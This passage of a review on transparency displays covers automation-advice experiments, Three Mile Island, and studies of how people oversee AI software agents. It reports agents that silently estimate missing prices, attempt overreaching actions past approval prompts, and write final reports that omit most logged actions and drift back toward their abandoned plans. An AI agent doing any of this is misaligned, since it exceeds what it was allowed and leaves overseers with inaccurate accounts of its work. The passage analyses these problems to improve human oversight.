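| Track people's eyes with the fuller display | They look at the map less | They look at the map less, or just as much | They look at the map just as much |
| Use advice that is right only half the time, and tell people so | They still agree more with the fuller display | They no longer agree more | They still agree more |
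| Add detailed graphs that have nothing to do with the advice | No change | No change | They agree more |

Studies of less reliable advice partly cover the experiment in the second row. Tatasciore and colleagues cite a finding that transparency can make people less likely to reject correct advice from an unreliable system. People could have judged the advice better or simply agreed more often, so interpreting the finding requires knowing how often they rejected wrong advice. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* mentions an earlier study in which transparency made decisions less accurate because people agreed too readily.

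### Taking the recommendation away

If people check less because the machine has already given them an answer, they should check more when it gives them only the information. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 142 students and a version of the vehicle task. Each student did 60 missions with a recommendation, which was right 82.5% of the time, and 60 without one.

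The students were also in three groups. The first saw no extra information, the second saw bar graphs of each vehicle's final scores, and the third saw the same graphs with the calculations behind them, including a symbol for each factor the system had used. After every mission, the two groups with graphs had three seconds to say whether the information had been accurate.

The students judged this correctly on 94% of missions without a recommendation and 93% of missions with one. The difference was statistically significant, so a recommendation seems to make people check a little less. But one percentage point is too small to explain much of the agreement bias. The effect may be larger in ordinary work, because these students knew they would be asked about accuracy and had a reason to check every time.

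The recommendation itself raised the share of correct choices from 85% to 89% and made correct decisions about a second faster. When students had a recommendation, those with graphs were right 91% of the time, more often than those without. When they had no recommendation, the graphs made no significant difference. Gegoff and colleagues had expected people to benefit more from the information when they had to decide for themselves.

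The paper concludes that the extra information improved decisions only when it came with a recommendation. This is too strong, because a direct test found no significant difference in the graphs' effect with and without a recommendation. It is safer to conclude that the results show no sign that withholding the recommendation makes people use the information better.

The experiment leaves open whether detail persuades people. The graphs sometimes favoured the wrong vehicle, even when there was no recommendation. If students with graphs chose the wrong vehicle on those missions more often than students without them, that would be good evidence that people trust detailed graphs too much even without a recommendation.

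### Why more detail can take less effort

The same experiment shows that the cost of information doesn't simply rise with the amount:

| | No graphs | Final scores only | Scores with workings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for a correct decision | 14.2 s | 19.9 s | 15.7 s |
| Self-rated workload (out of 100) | 51.3 | 59.3 | 52.9 |

Students who saw the most detailed graphs were faster and rated their workload lower than those who saw only the final scores. Gegoff and colleagues attribute this to the simple symbols in the detailed version, and suggest that people may have had to work harder in experiments that used long texts or complicated graphics. The kind of detail probably matters too, because a student who sees only a final score of 20 has to redo the calculation to check it, while one who sees the workings can look for a missing rain symbol.

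The students with graphs took longer on average than those without. Part of this difference may come from the question about accuracy, which only the students with graphs had to answer and probably prepared for while choosing a vehicle, so it is hard to tell how much time the graphs alone added.

For the convoy's drone, this is a reason not to show a bare figure such as "route score 82", which the operator can't check without knowing what went into it. A short list of what the planner considered, such as the storm, the fuel reserve and closed airspace, takes up more of the screen but makes an omission easier to spot.

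### Letting the operator choose

Designers could also let the operator decide how much detail to see. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this in their two 2025 experiments, on the theory that people who have asked for information are more likely to use it properly. Each student did 50 missions in which they could choose between the plainer and the fuller display. The fuller one appeared without delay and added little clutter.

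Students asked for more information on 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second. Many had fixed habits. In the second experiment, 21 of the 88 students never asked and 12 asked every time.

In the first experiment, students looked over each mission for six seconds and rated its difficulty before they chose a display. They rated missions 5.5 out of 10 on average when they went on to choose the fuller display, and 3.9 when they didn't. They didn't choose the fuller display significantly more often when a mistake would cost them more money.

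Having the choice didn't improve sensitivity or correct rejections in either experiment. With it, students accepted more correct advice than with the plainer display, but no more than when they always had the fuller one. In the first experiment, they rated their workload higher after the missions with a choice, even though there were half as many of these as missions without one. This difference didn't reappear in the second experiment, where students rated their workload after every mission and could switch to the fuller display at any time by clicking a button.

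Tatasciore and colleagues are rightly cautious about concluding that students should have asked for more information. Students mostly asked for help with hard missions, so comparing their accuracy with and without the fuller display would confuse the effect of the display with the difficulty of the mission. In an earlier experiment by Vered and colleagues, people asked for more information on 68% of trials. They decided faster than people who had to step through all of it, and were about as accurate. Letting people choose may therefore save time compared with making them read everything.

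Mission difficulty is also a poor guide to whether the advice is wrong. A planner can miss a storm on an easy route, and the operator may see no reason to look further. In the first experiment, students had to choose a display before they saw the recommendation, so they couldn't respond to odd advice by asking for more information. Students in the second experiment could, but they still didn't refuse significantly more wrong advice. The same problem could affect Kent and colleagues' proposed display, which shows reasoning only on request. The software could show the details automatically when it detects something unusual, such as an old weather report, but this wouldn't help with problems it doesn't detect.

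### Explaining before and after the work

The National Academies report mentions sceptics who would move most explanations to planning before a mission and debriefing after it. They argue that organisations often introduce automation because people have too much to do, and that reading the machine's explanations while working uses up some of the attention the automation was meant to save.

Suppose the operator and the planning software work from the same rules, set before the convoy leaves. The drone will go round any storm on its eastern side, return to the road as soon as it can, and fly home if its fuel falls below a certain level. When it turns east an hour later, the word "storm" is enough to tell the operator what the drone is doing, why, and what it will do next. Without these shared rules, the display would have to explain all three. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who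 studies automated planning, and several colleagues similarly think that people need an explanation only where their model of the situation differs from the machine's.

In a meta-analysis of 46 samples with 2,136 people, Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found that debriefings improved performance by about 25% on average. This is only indirect support for the proposal, because a person can answer follow-up questions and change their habits after a debriefing, while a drone's planning software might not do either.

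Most of the workload ratings count against the objection. Fuller displays seldom increased workload in the 2022 review, and they reduced it in the pooled analysis from Western Australia. The study of Army aviators by Vogl and colleagues is a more relevant test, because the aviators had up to four jobs at once. The extra panel made almost no difference to their self-rated workload. Their pupils showed no sign of extra effort either. Pupils tend to widen with mental effort, and the aviators' were about 9% wider than at rest without the panel and about 6% wider with it.

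However, the vehicle task is a weak test of an objection about busy people, because the students had little else to do. Tatasciore and colleagues cite two other experiments, one that gave people a second task and one that put them under high time pressure. Both conditions made people less accurate, and transparency did not protect against this. This suggests that people benefit less from the extra information when they most need help, though it doesn't show that the information did harm.

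Workload ratings can also miss the problem that the objection raises. A rating given after ten minutes may hardly reflect five seconds in which the operator was reading about the storm and missed a warning from another drone. In Skraaning and Jamieson's third nuclear experiment, for example, the separate displays didn't change workload, but crews who had them detected fewer deviations. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that crews had trouble watching both the plant and the automation, and that the separate displays distracted them. This is the best evidence for the objection among these experiments, although the type of automation may also have contributed.

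Some explanations have to be given during the flight, because nobody knows beforehand that a weather report will be four hours old or that a fuel gauge will fail. In the RoboLeader experiments, people rejected wrong advice more often when they could compare the planner's reason with a message that arrived during the mission. A briefing before the flight can cover the drone's rules and priorities, which stay the same throughout. The display then only needs to show which rule applies now, the facts behind it, and anything that departs from the agreed plan.

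## Plan views and activity logs for AI software agents

Suppose a parent asks a browsing agent how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets for four visits. The agent has to find the right pages, read several prices and do some arithmetic. It can go wrong at any of these steps and still produce a neat dollar figure. The parent is the operator, and the display is mostly text.

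Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, used this task to study Magentic-UI, an interface for agents that browse the web, run code and work with files. Its screen has five main parts:

| Part | What it shows | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | A list of proposed steps | Edit it before the agent starts |
| Trace | A line of text for each action, with a summary for each group of actions | Open or close a group |
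| Browser view | The live page, and later a series of screenshots | Take over the browser, or jump from an action to its screenshot |
| Approval request | A question before an action the agent can't undo | Accept or reject |
| Final summary | The answer and a short account of the process | Ask for changes in the chat |

Coding agents have similar displays, with file edits and commands in the trace. In the SAT model, the plan and the current action belong to level 1, and the agent's commentary on its actions to level 2. These displays show little level 3 information. The parent can see that the agent intends to look up the children's price, but not how likely it is to find one or what it will do if it can't.

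### How this differs from a vehicle display

The convoy's operator can compare the drone's route with the storm because both are on the same map. A step such as "find the youth ticket price" has no equivalent of that map, so the parent can judge it only by reading it and thinking about it. A trace also gives one line each to opening a page and guessing a price, which makes them look equally important when they aren't.

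A drone's actions are mostly movements, which a single line can show. *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) uses 12 kinds of action to describe the work of one coding agent, including searching, editing files, running commands and handing work to other agents.

The biggest difference is probably that the operator doesn't watch continuously. Eight of the twelve people in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study wanted to leave the agent running while they did something else. The 17 experienced developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026) set limits in advance, planned with the agent, watched it live and reviewed its work afterwards. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) surveyed software practitioners and found that 30.8% reviewed changes step by step. Several of its interviewees skipped the agent's displayed reasoning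 because reading it took too much time or attention. Operators therefore have to be able to use a trace to review the agent's work later, as well as to follow it live.

Reviewing a record of an agent's activity is slow. In *ReUseIt* (Liu, Sra and colleagues, 2026), six people watched screen recordings of web agents failing at tasks. Each person took about 15 minutes to find the faults in three recordings and about another 15 to work out guidance for the agent, even though they knew that every run had failed. The paper's own system replaces the replay with checkpoints, which describe the state a web page should be in before and after each important step. Nine people who tried it completed more tasks, with less guidance, than with two other methods. But the checkpoints also help the agent correct itself, so the improvement may have come mainly from a better agent.

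### Small errors in a long trace

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents. In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once in Magentic-UI. Among runs that didn't hit technical problems or run out of time, the final result was wrong in one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe searches and ten of twelve aquarium calculations.

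The mistakes were easy to overlook. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of the three got the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Two participants noticed this, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching.

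Participants who noticed a problem didn't always act on it. One saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and remarked that this defeated the point, but decided to trust the answer anyway. Another noticed that the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes and thought five was probably good enough. The second decision is reasonable, but it shows why such tasks are hard to score, since people often decide what counts as a good answer only after they have seen one.

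### Three shorter views

Participants found the trace long and repetitive, so the second study tested three summaries of it. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The citation view was a short written justification of the answer with links to screenshots. The specification view listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each one the agent had met. It then listed the agent's assumptions, such as that a museum member would bring no guests.

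Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, judged finished runs by an agent based on GPT-4o. They could always consult the original trace beside the summary.

| | Flowchart | Citation | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers judged correctly | 9 of 23 | 12 of 23 | 15 of 23 |
| Right answers judged correctly | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| Average time | 391 s | 390 s | 525 s |

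Participants did best with the specification view, but they took longest with it and went back to the original trace more often. Each view had its own three tasks, so the specification view may have done better partly because its tasks were easier. The participants' rankings also slightly complicate the case for shortening the trace. On average they liked the full Magentic-UI display least, but those who also ranked the displays for checking an answer put it first.

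### Faster and more confident, but not more accurate

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the specification into the trace. A green tick marked each requirement the agent had met, a yellow question mark each one it had left unclear, and a red cross each one it had contradicted. Clicking on a requirement or an assumption took the person to the relevant text and screenshot. The researchers wrote these entries by hand from the agent's account of its work, so a requirement the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a green tick.

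Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, from an agent based on GPT-5. They judged four with a copy of the original display and four with the redesigned one. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the differences as Hedges' g, which is measured in standard deviations and corrected for small samples.

- People who found an error did so faster with the redesign, in 230 seconds instead of 271 (g = −0.65, with a 95% interval from −1.54 to 0.12).
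- Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 77% against 73% (g = 0.18, from −0.52 to 0.94).
- People who missed an error were more confident in their judgement, at 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6 (g = 0.85, from 0.01 to 1.88).

Only the last interval excludes zero, and it does so barely. The first and last comparisons treat several judgements by the same person as if they came from different people, so their intervals are probably too narrow.

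The published averages are detailed enough to work out how many judgements of each kind people made:

| | Original: number | Original: confidence | Redesign: number | Redesign: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, refused | 13 | 3.5 | 13 | 4.2 |
| Wrong answer, accepted | 11 | 3.6 | 11 | 4.8 |
| Right answer, accepted | 22 | 5.1 | 24 | 4.7 |
| Right answer, refused | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | none |

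People caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. Accuracy rose slightly only because they accepted two more right answers, much as in Tatasciore and colleagues' experiments.

The confidence figures are more worrying than the effect size alone. With the original display, people were less confident when they accepted a wrong answer (3.6) than when they accepted a right one (5.1), and that doubt could have prompted them to check again. With the redesign, the two figures were almost the same (4.8 and 4.7), so people's confidence no longer indicated whether they had accepted a wrong answer.

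GPT-5 was a leading model at the time of the study, but newer models have since overtaken it. An agent that makes fewer mistakes should give people fewer wrong answers to accept, but it also gives them less practice at catching them.

### Why a reasonable process misled people

When participants in the second study accepted a wrong answer, half of them explained at least once that the agent's process made sense. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable". But an agent can follow sensible steps, fail to find a price, and guess one. Judging by process is fairer with a colleague, who would probably mention that they couldn't find the price.

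A flowchart for the aquarium task might read "find daily prices", "find pass prices", "multiply by four" and "subtract". These steps are correct, but if the agent guessed the youth price in the first step and made it $5 too high, the saving for one child would come out $20 too high. The flowchart would look the same as it would for a correct answer. An operator checking the sequence would miss the error because it is in how the agent carried out a step, not in the plan.

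Screenshots misled some participants in a similar way. They accepted a wrong answer because they could see a screenshot for everything they had thought to check. But screenshots show only the pages the agent opened, and the problem may be that it never opened a relevant page. In the third study, every participant felt on at least one task that the agent hadn't been thorough enough. One said they could check particular facts but not whether the search was complete.

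Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks added to the false confidence. They could test this by removing the ticks, so that people had to decide for themselves whether the agent had met each requirement. Fewer participants in the third study than in the second defended a wrong answer by calling the process reasonable, which is mildly encouraging. But one who did also said that the requirements and assumptions made sense, so a tidy specification can reassure people as a tidy flowchart can.

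Participants also used the process to find mistakes, such as the agent never checking whether a reviewer had children, so hiding it would not solve the problem. Some felt lost when the specification view separated the facts from the order in which the agent had found them. For the parent, the most useful line would probably be "youth price not found, estimated at $25", placed beside the answer with a link to the step where the agent made the estimate.

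### Reviewing the plan before the agent starts

A plan is much shorter than a trace, and the operator can read it before anything has gone wrong. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how much this helps. In a simulation, 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying by credit card, and could take part in the planning, the step-by-step execution, or both. The agent worked well when the plan was good and people helped carry it out where necessary. But people easily misplaced their trust when a plan merely looked plausible. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues read this as evidence that involving people in planning doesn't lead them to trust an agent appropriately.

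This study, with 248 participants, is by far the largest of the agent studies here. It found the same problem with plans that the smaller studies found with traces. People can tell whether a list of steps sounds sensible, but a wrong list often sounds sensible too.

*Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) examines how people use an editable plan. Twenty-four people used an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to build or analyse spreadsheets for tasks such as making a household budget or choosing a film. Each person did one task with a plan mode and one without. In plan mode, the agent asked questions about the task and then wrote a plan of at most seven one-sentence steps. People could edit, reorder or delete steps, or run only the first few.

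Only ten of the 24 participants made any change to the first plan. Two edited it directly, and six ran part of it. The finished spreadsheets were much the same with and without the plan. Even so, 14 participants praised being able to edit the steps, and most preferred plan mode, especially for building something new.

The agent's questions seem to have mattered more than its plan. People answered 88 of the 99 questions, and those answers supplied 44% of the requirements they gave the agent. The share of requirements that came up only after people had seen the agent's first attempt was 41% without plan mode and 14% with it. Plan mode took slightly longer (10.4 minutes against 8.8), although the agent generated about a third less text and code.

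These tasks had no right answer, so the study can't show whether people would have caught a bad plan. Kumar and colleagues also gave a longer introduction to plan mode, which may have made people like it more. For the aquarium task, the result suggests that asking the parent "Do you live in Washington State?" would help more than showing a plan step that reads "find the ticket prices", which the parent would probably approve without thinking about it.

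Many coding agents, including Claude Code and Cursor, also have a plan mode. Kumar and colleagues surveyed several in June 2026 and found that most didn't let people edit the plan in place or run only part of it. The lack of these features may matter less than it seems, since people seldom used them.

### Repairing a plan halfway through

An operator may need the plan most when a task has started to go wrong. *PLOVER* (Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that keeps the plan on screen while an agent works with ordinary desktop programs. The system divides the plan into completed steps, which stay fixed, and pending steps, which the operator can change without restarting the task. The operator can edit a step, type a correction or circle the right button on a screenshot. Plover then proposes new pending steps and marks what has changed, and the agent continues once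 the operator approves.

Venkatesan and colleagues tested Plover on 38 tasks that an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed. Plover completed 12 of them alone. The first author then helped with the other 26, giving about two short corrections per task. Of those 26, 23 improved, with 17 becoming complete successes and six becoming partial ones.

The author knew the system thoroughly, so Venkatesan and colleagues rightly call this an upper bound on what repair can do. It may also overstate the benefit of repair because agents often succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. In Liu and colleagues' preliminary tests, web agents succeeded in only about 28% of runs, yet they completed every task at least once. Some of the 26 tasks might therefore have gone better on an unaided second attempt, which a fair comparison would have included. Outside users tried only an early prototype, in a study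 of six people that shaped the design.

In 12 of the 26 cases, the agent drifted off course while carrying out the plan, which nobody could have seen by reviewing the plan beforehand. In four of those 12, a bad plan had caused the drift. These four cases were the hardest to repair and included two of the three tasks that never improved. Reviewing the plan early is therefore worth some effort, but the agent's work still needs to be checked later.

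In another test, Venkatesan and colleagues compared plans that the system wrote for 25 tasks with recordings of the same tasks. The agent could carry out 97% of the steps as written, but the plans covered only 62% of the stages in the recordings, and their order matched poorly. This suggests that a bad plan can be hard to spot because an operator who reads it line by line will find almost nothing wrong.

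### Traces that are quicker to search

Two other interfaces made traces much easier to read. AgentGUI (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) separates an agent's reasoning from its tool calls, gives each type of event its own look and draws a timeline of where the time went. Yan and colleagues' VibeTrace draws a coding agent's actions as a branching chart, with larger symbols for slower actions and red for failed ones. The operator can go back to any earlier action and start a new branch from there.

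| | AgentGUI | VibeTrace |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 8 | 20 |
| Compared with | The agent's standard dashboard | The coding tool's standard text log |
| Time per question | 90 s, down from 145 s | 44 s, down from 100 s |
| Correct answers | 93%, up from 80% | 95%, up from 76% |
| Model behind the traces | Qwen3.5-27B | Not stated |

All four differences were statistically significant, but eight people is very few, and one of them lowered the standard dashboard's average by getting only half of the questions right. The agreement between the two studies is more convincing than either result alone because they used different designs, agents and questions.

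A chart of actions did well here, whereas the flowchart did worst in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' second study, probably because the studies asked different kinds of questions. Zhao and colleagues asked people to find facts, such as how long a stage took or which files the agent had produced, and told them where in the interface to look. Yan and colleagues asked multiple-choice questions about what the agent had done, where an error was or what had caused it. Someone who knows there is an error can follow the red symbols to it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked only whether the answer was right, so people had to think of what might be wrong themselves.

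The red symbols mark only actions that failed, such as a command that returned an error. A guessed ticket price would be recorded as a successful action, so it would look like every other step. AgentGUI and VibeTrace provide good evidence that layout helps people search a trace for something specific, but almost none that people would notice the guess.

### Working on something else in the meantime

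Operators look away, so a display also has to signal when they should look back. *Sidekick* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) puts a small window on top of whatever the person is doing. The window shows a one-sentence summary of the agent's progress, a thumbnail of its screen and a colour. A second model compares screenshots from before and after each action to assess whether the action worked. The colour changes from green to yellow after more than three failures in a row, then to orange and red, when the agent pauses. When the person returns, Sidekick plays a short narrated replay of what the agent has done.

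Thirty people did arithmetic while an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 copied scores into a spreadsheet. The researchers had told the agent to put two random mistakes in each column of 16 scores, and the penalty for an uncorrected mistake was four times the reward for a correct score. Everyone also did both tasks without an agent, and again with each of two plainer displays.

| | No agent | Chat only | Chat and small text window | Sidekick |
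|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total score | 115 | 148 | 139 | 162 |
| Spreadsheet errors | not compared | 2.51 | 2.32 | 1.31 |

Sidekick roughly halved errors compared with chat alone. People checked on the agent about as often with each display, and Sidekick didn't worsen their arithmetic. Sidekick's advantage over chat in total score was not statistically significant, and some participants found it too busy and preferred plain chat.

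The small text window did no better than chat. Its colour never changed, and one participant said this "made it seem everything was fine". Others didn't have time to read it while calculating. A window whose colour never changes may be worse than no window, because it gives people a reason not to check.

Most participants praised the changing colour, but it is unlikely to explain the whole result. It responds to several failures in a row, so a single wrong score that the agent typed successfully would probably not trigger it. The replay and the thumbnail seem better suited to catching such mistakes. Chang and colleagues changed everything at once, so they can't say which part helped. Still, the experiment gives some support to the idea from the warship experiments that busy people need a short account of what has changed rather than a complete list.

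### Approving actions one at a time

An approval request spares the operator much of the reading, since the agent stops and asks about a single action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how OpenAI combined such requests with other controls in its browsing agent, Operator. The agent asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the person to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks. The report adds that both Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity see "approval fatigue", where people get used to these requests and start to approve them without looking, as a central weakness.

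*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared several ways of supervising an agent that sometimes tried to do more than it should. People who reviewed requests as the agent worked approved 96 of 238 overreaching actions (40%). Each person faced only seven such actions, so long-term fatigue is unlikely to be the main reason. People may have failed to see that an action went beyond the task.

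Another group wrote a permission policy before the agent started, but this didn't help. In the initial sample of 94 people, the share of overreaching actions blocked was 25 percentage points lower in this group. Only 16 of the 94 were in the policy group, but even the smallest drop in the 95% interval is about ten points. When their policy left a decision to them, they approved 67% of the overreaching actions. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 40%, because each person's policy determined which actions they saw.

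A request that offers only "accept" and "reject" also gives the operator no way to add what they know. Four participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study wanted to answer with an alternative. Amazon's Bedrock Agents allows something close to this by handing control back to the person, who can change an action's details or add missing information before it goes ahead. The parent could then correct the number of children on a ticket order without rejecting the order and explaining why.

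## When the display does not match the system

An operator who reads every label on the screen can still misunderstand the system if a label is wrong or incomplete. This problem differs from that of the pilots who overlooked a correct mode label, and a more conspicuous label won't solve it. A display can show what someone told the system to do instead of what it did, use one label for two states that behave differently, or report only part of what happened, as a software agent's final message usually does.

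### The valve light at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, pressure rose in the cooling system of a reactor at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened to let steam out, as designed, but then stuck open. Instruments in the control room indicated that it was closed, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), so the operators didn't realise that the reactor was losing cooling water. The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. The operators could have stopped the leak by closing a backup valve, but they saw no reason to.

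The President's Commission that investigated the accident found that the light for this valve showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. The plant had installed the light after the valve stuck open a year earlier, so people there knew the valve could stick. Yet after a signal to close, the light would look the same whether the valve had closed or stuck open.

After the accident, the regulator required plants to show the actual position of such valves in the control room, as the NRC's *Task II.D* records. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) evaluated sensors that detect escaping steam by its sound. They attach to the outside of a valve or a nearby pipe and pick up the noise of flowing steam, which is much louder than the background noise around a tightly shut valve.

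The US Department of Energy (DOE) warned in a 1993 standard that a valve's position light can also be wrong because of a fault in the sensor, the signal or the lamp, and that some of these faults had gone unnoticed for a long time. It told staff to do independent checks at the valve itself unless radiation or another hazard prevented this.

A display can show the command and the measurement together, so that the operator can see when they disagree. Suppose the operator of the convoy's drone orders it to switch on its infrared camera:

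| Command | Measured state | What the display could show |
|---|---|---|
| On | On | Camera on |
| On | Off | Ordered on 12 seconds ago, still off |
| On | No signal | Ordered on, not confirmed |
| Off | On | Ordered off 12 seconds ago, still on |

The elapsed time is useful because a camera needs a few seconds to start. If the display raised an alarm during those seconds, operators would soon learn to ignore its alarms.

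### When one label covers two states

A display can be accurate and still hide a difference that matters. Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann published a test for this in *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction* (2002). It checks whether an operator who has learned how the machine works and can see the display is always able to predict which mode comes next. The analyst has to write down four things:

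- the machine's internal states and every event that moves it from one to another, including events that need no action by the operator
- which differences between those states matter for the operator's task
- what the display shows in each state
- the user model, which is what the operator expects each event to do, for example from reading the manual

The analyst, or a computer program, then runs the machine and the user model side by side through every possible sequence of events. The machine follows its real rules, while the user model changes only in response to what the operator does or can see. The display fails if the two are ever in different modes, if the machine can make a change that the user model lacks, or if the user model includes a change that the machine won't make.

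Suppose the drone has a HOLD mode, in which it circles over one spot, and a RESUME button. Pressing RESUME sends the drone on along the road if it has enough fuel to finish the route, and sends it home if it doesn't. The display shows HOLD in both cases, and the manual's only instruction is to press RESUME to continue the route.

| Event | What the drone is really doing | Display | What the operator expects |
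|---|---|---|---|
| Mission starts | Following the route | ROUTE | Following the route |
| Operator presses HOLD | Holding, enough fuel | HOLD | Holding |
| Fuel falls below the limit | Holding, too little fuel | HOLD | Holding |
| Operator presses RESUME | Flying home | HOME | Following the route |

The display fails the test in the last row, although every label is correct. The word HOME reveals the change only after the drone has turned away from the convoy.

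A better manual could explain that RESUME leads to ROUTE or HOME depending on the fuel, but the operator still couldn't predict which without seeing the fuel level and the limit. If the screen has a fuel bar with the limit marked on it, the manual and the display together give the operator enough information to predict the result. The operator then has to remember to check the bar before each press.

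A simpler fix is to split the label into "HOLD, next: ROUTE" and "HOLD, next: HOME". The label then changes when the fuel falls below the limit, so the operator can predict what RESUME will do. The designer could also change the machine, for example by making RESUME always continue the route and adding a separate button for flying home.

The drone could have hundreds of fuel levels while it is holding, but the repaired display needs only two labels for them because RESUME has only two possible effects. In 2007, Heymann and Degani published an algorithm for finding which states a display can safely merge. Two states can share a label only if they respond alike to later button presses as well as the next one. If RESUME leads to ROUTE from both states, but the drone will later ignore HOLD in one case, the two states need different labels.

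Passing the test doesn't guarantee that the display is good. *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, a review by Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, describes this kind of method as mathematical proof about a suitably scaled model of a system. The proof therefore applies to the real system only if the model is accurate. If an engineer had assumed that the valve at Three Mile Island always closed on command, its indicator light would have passed. The test also assumes that the operator notices the label and remembers what it means.

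This test is harder to apply to software agents, because nobody can list the internal states of a large language model in this way. But it could work well on the ordinary software around an agent, such as its permission settings. For example, if a "continue" button sometimes approves one action and sometimes approves all later ones, two different settings may share one label.

### How much of the work a final report covers

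A coding agent writes the final report on its own work, so the operator reads the agent's account of what it did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such reports with what the agents had done in 5,851 sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions in which developers use coding agents on their own projects. About 83% of the sessions used Claude Code.

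The researchers compared the plan the agent stated, its final report, and the log of its tool calls. The software around the agent records the log, so the agent doesn't write it. The researchers used a language model to break the plans and reports into single steps, then sorted those steps and the logged actions into six types, such as reading files, writing files, executing commands and using the network.

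In the formulas, P is the plan, L is the log, R is the report, and |P| is the number of steps in the plan. LCS is the length of the longest series of steps that appears in the same order in both records, even if other steps come between them.

divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L) ÷ |P|

omission = 1 − (logged actions that the report refers to ÷ |L|)

repair = LCS(R, P) ÷ |R| − LCS(R, L) ÷ |R|

Divergence is zero if the agent did everything it planned in the planned order. Repair is positive if the report resembles the plan more than it resembles the log.

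Suppose an agent plans to read a settings file, edit a program and run the tests. It reads the file and edits the program, but then it edits a second file and downloads a package instead of running the tests. It reports that it completed the three planned steps.

| Record | Steps |
|---|---|
| Plan | read, write, execute |
| Log | read, write, write, network |
| Report | read, write, execute |

The plan and the log share "read, write", which is two of the three planned steps, so divergence is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. The report refers to two of the four logged actions, so omission is 1 − 2/4 = 1/2. All three steps in the report match the plan but only two match the log, so repair is 3/3 − 2/3 = 1/3.

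If the agent had instead reported "read, write, network", omission would be 1/4 and repair would be −1/3. Omission counts only the actions the report leaves out, so the false claim about the tests doesn't by itself raise it.

The real sessions gave these results:

| Measure | Sessions | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence | 2,646 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Omission | 5,115 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Repair | 2,327 | 0.11 | 0 |

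On average, a report mentioned 9.4% of the agent's actions. The researchers asked a language model to reconstruct, from the report alone, which types of action the agent had taken. It scored 0.20 on a scale where 1 is a perfect reconstruction.

Most of the omission occurs because the reports are short. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims, each of which could match at most one action, so the report could cover no more than 7% of the actions even if every claim was accurate. Omission was only about 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

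### Drift towards the plan

Reports resembled the plan more than the log, which counts as positive repair, in only 38.7% of sessions. But repair rose as the agent departed further from its plan, with a correlation of 0.55. The report usually resembled the log more when the agent had followed its plan exactly, and the plan more when the agent had abandoned most of it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich conclude that reports move back towards the plan when the agent departs from it.

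The formulas guarantee part of this pattern. If divergence is zero, the whole plan appears in the log in the right order, so no report can match the plan better than it matches the log. More generally, repair can never be higher than

divergence × |P| ÷ |R|

In the example, this limit is 1/3, the same as the repair score. The limit rises with divergence, so repair can rise too, even if the agent ignores its plan when it writes the report. The researchers found nearly the same relationship after adjusting for the lengths of the three records, but that adjustment doesn't remove the limit. A better check would be to replace each report with one of similar length from another session. If repair still rose as steeply, the formulas could explain the drift.

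The six types of action are also coarse. If an agent plans to edit one file but edits another, the planned and actual edits both count as writing, so the divergence score doesn't change and the agent appears to have followed its plan.

One of the study's two validation checks failed. The language model's extraction of plans agreed well enough with hand coding, but its labels for whether the log supported a claim did not. These labels matched the hand coding on 56% of 99 claims, only a little more than chance (Cohen's kappa 0.185, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The model labelled 67% of the claims as supported, compared with 36% in the hand coding.

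The researchers therefore drew no conclusion about how often agents' claims are false. They give the model's figure, 35.3% of claims unsupported, only as a description. The failed check casts little doubt on the omission score. The same model matched about half of the claims to actions for that score, but the reports are so short that even perfect matching could hardly change the result.

### Which omissions mislead

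A useful summary has to leave out most actions, which is the obvious objection to the one-in-eleven figure. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich accept this point, since a report that mentioned everything would be as long as the log. If an agent opened forty files while looking for a bug, its operator probably needs to know about two of them.

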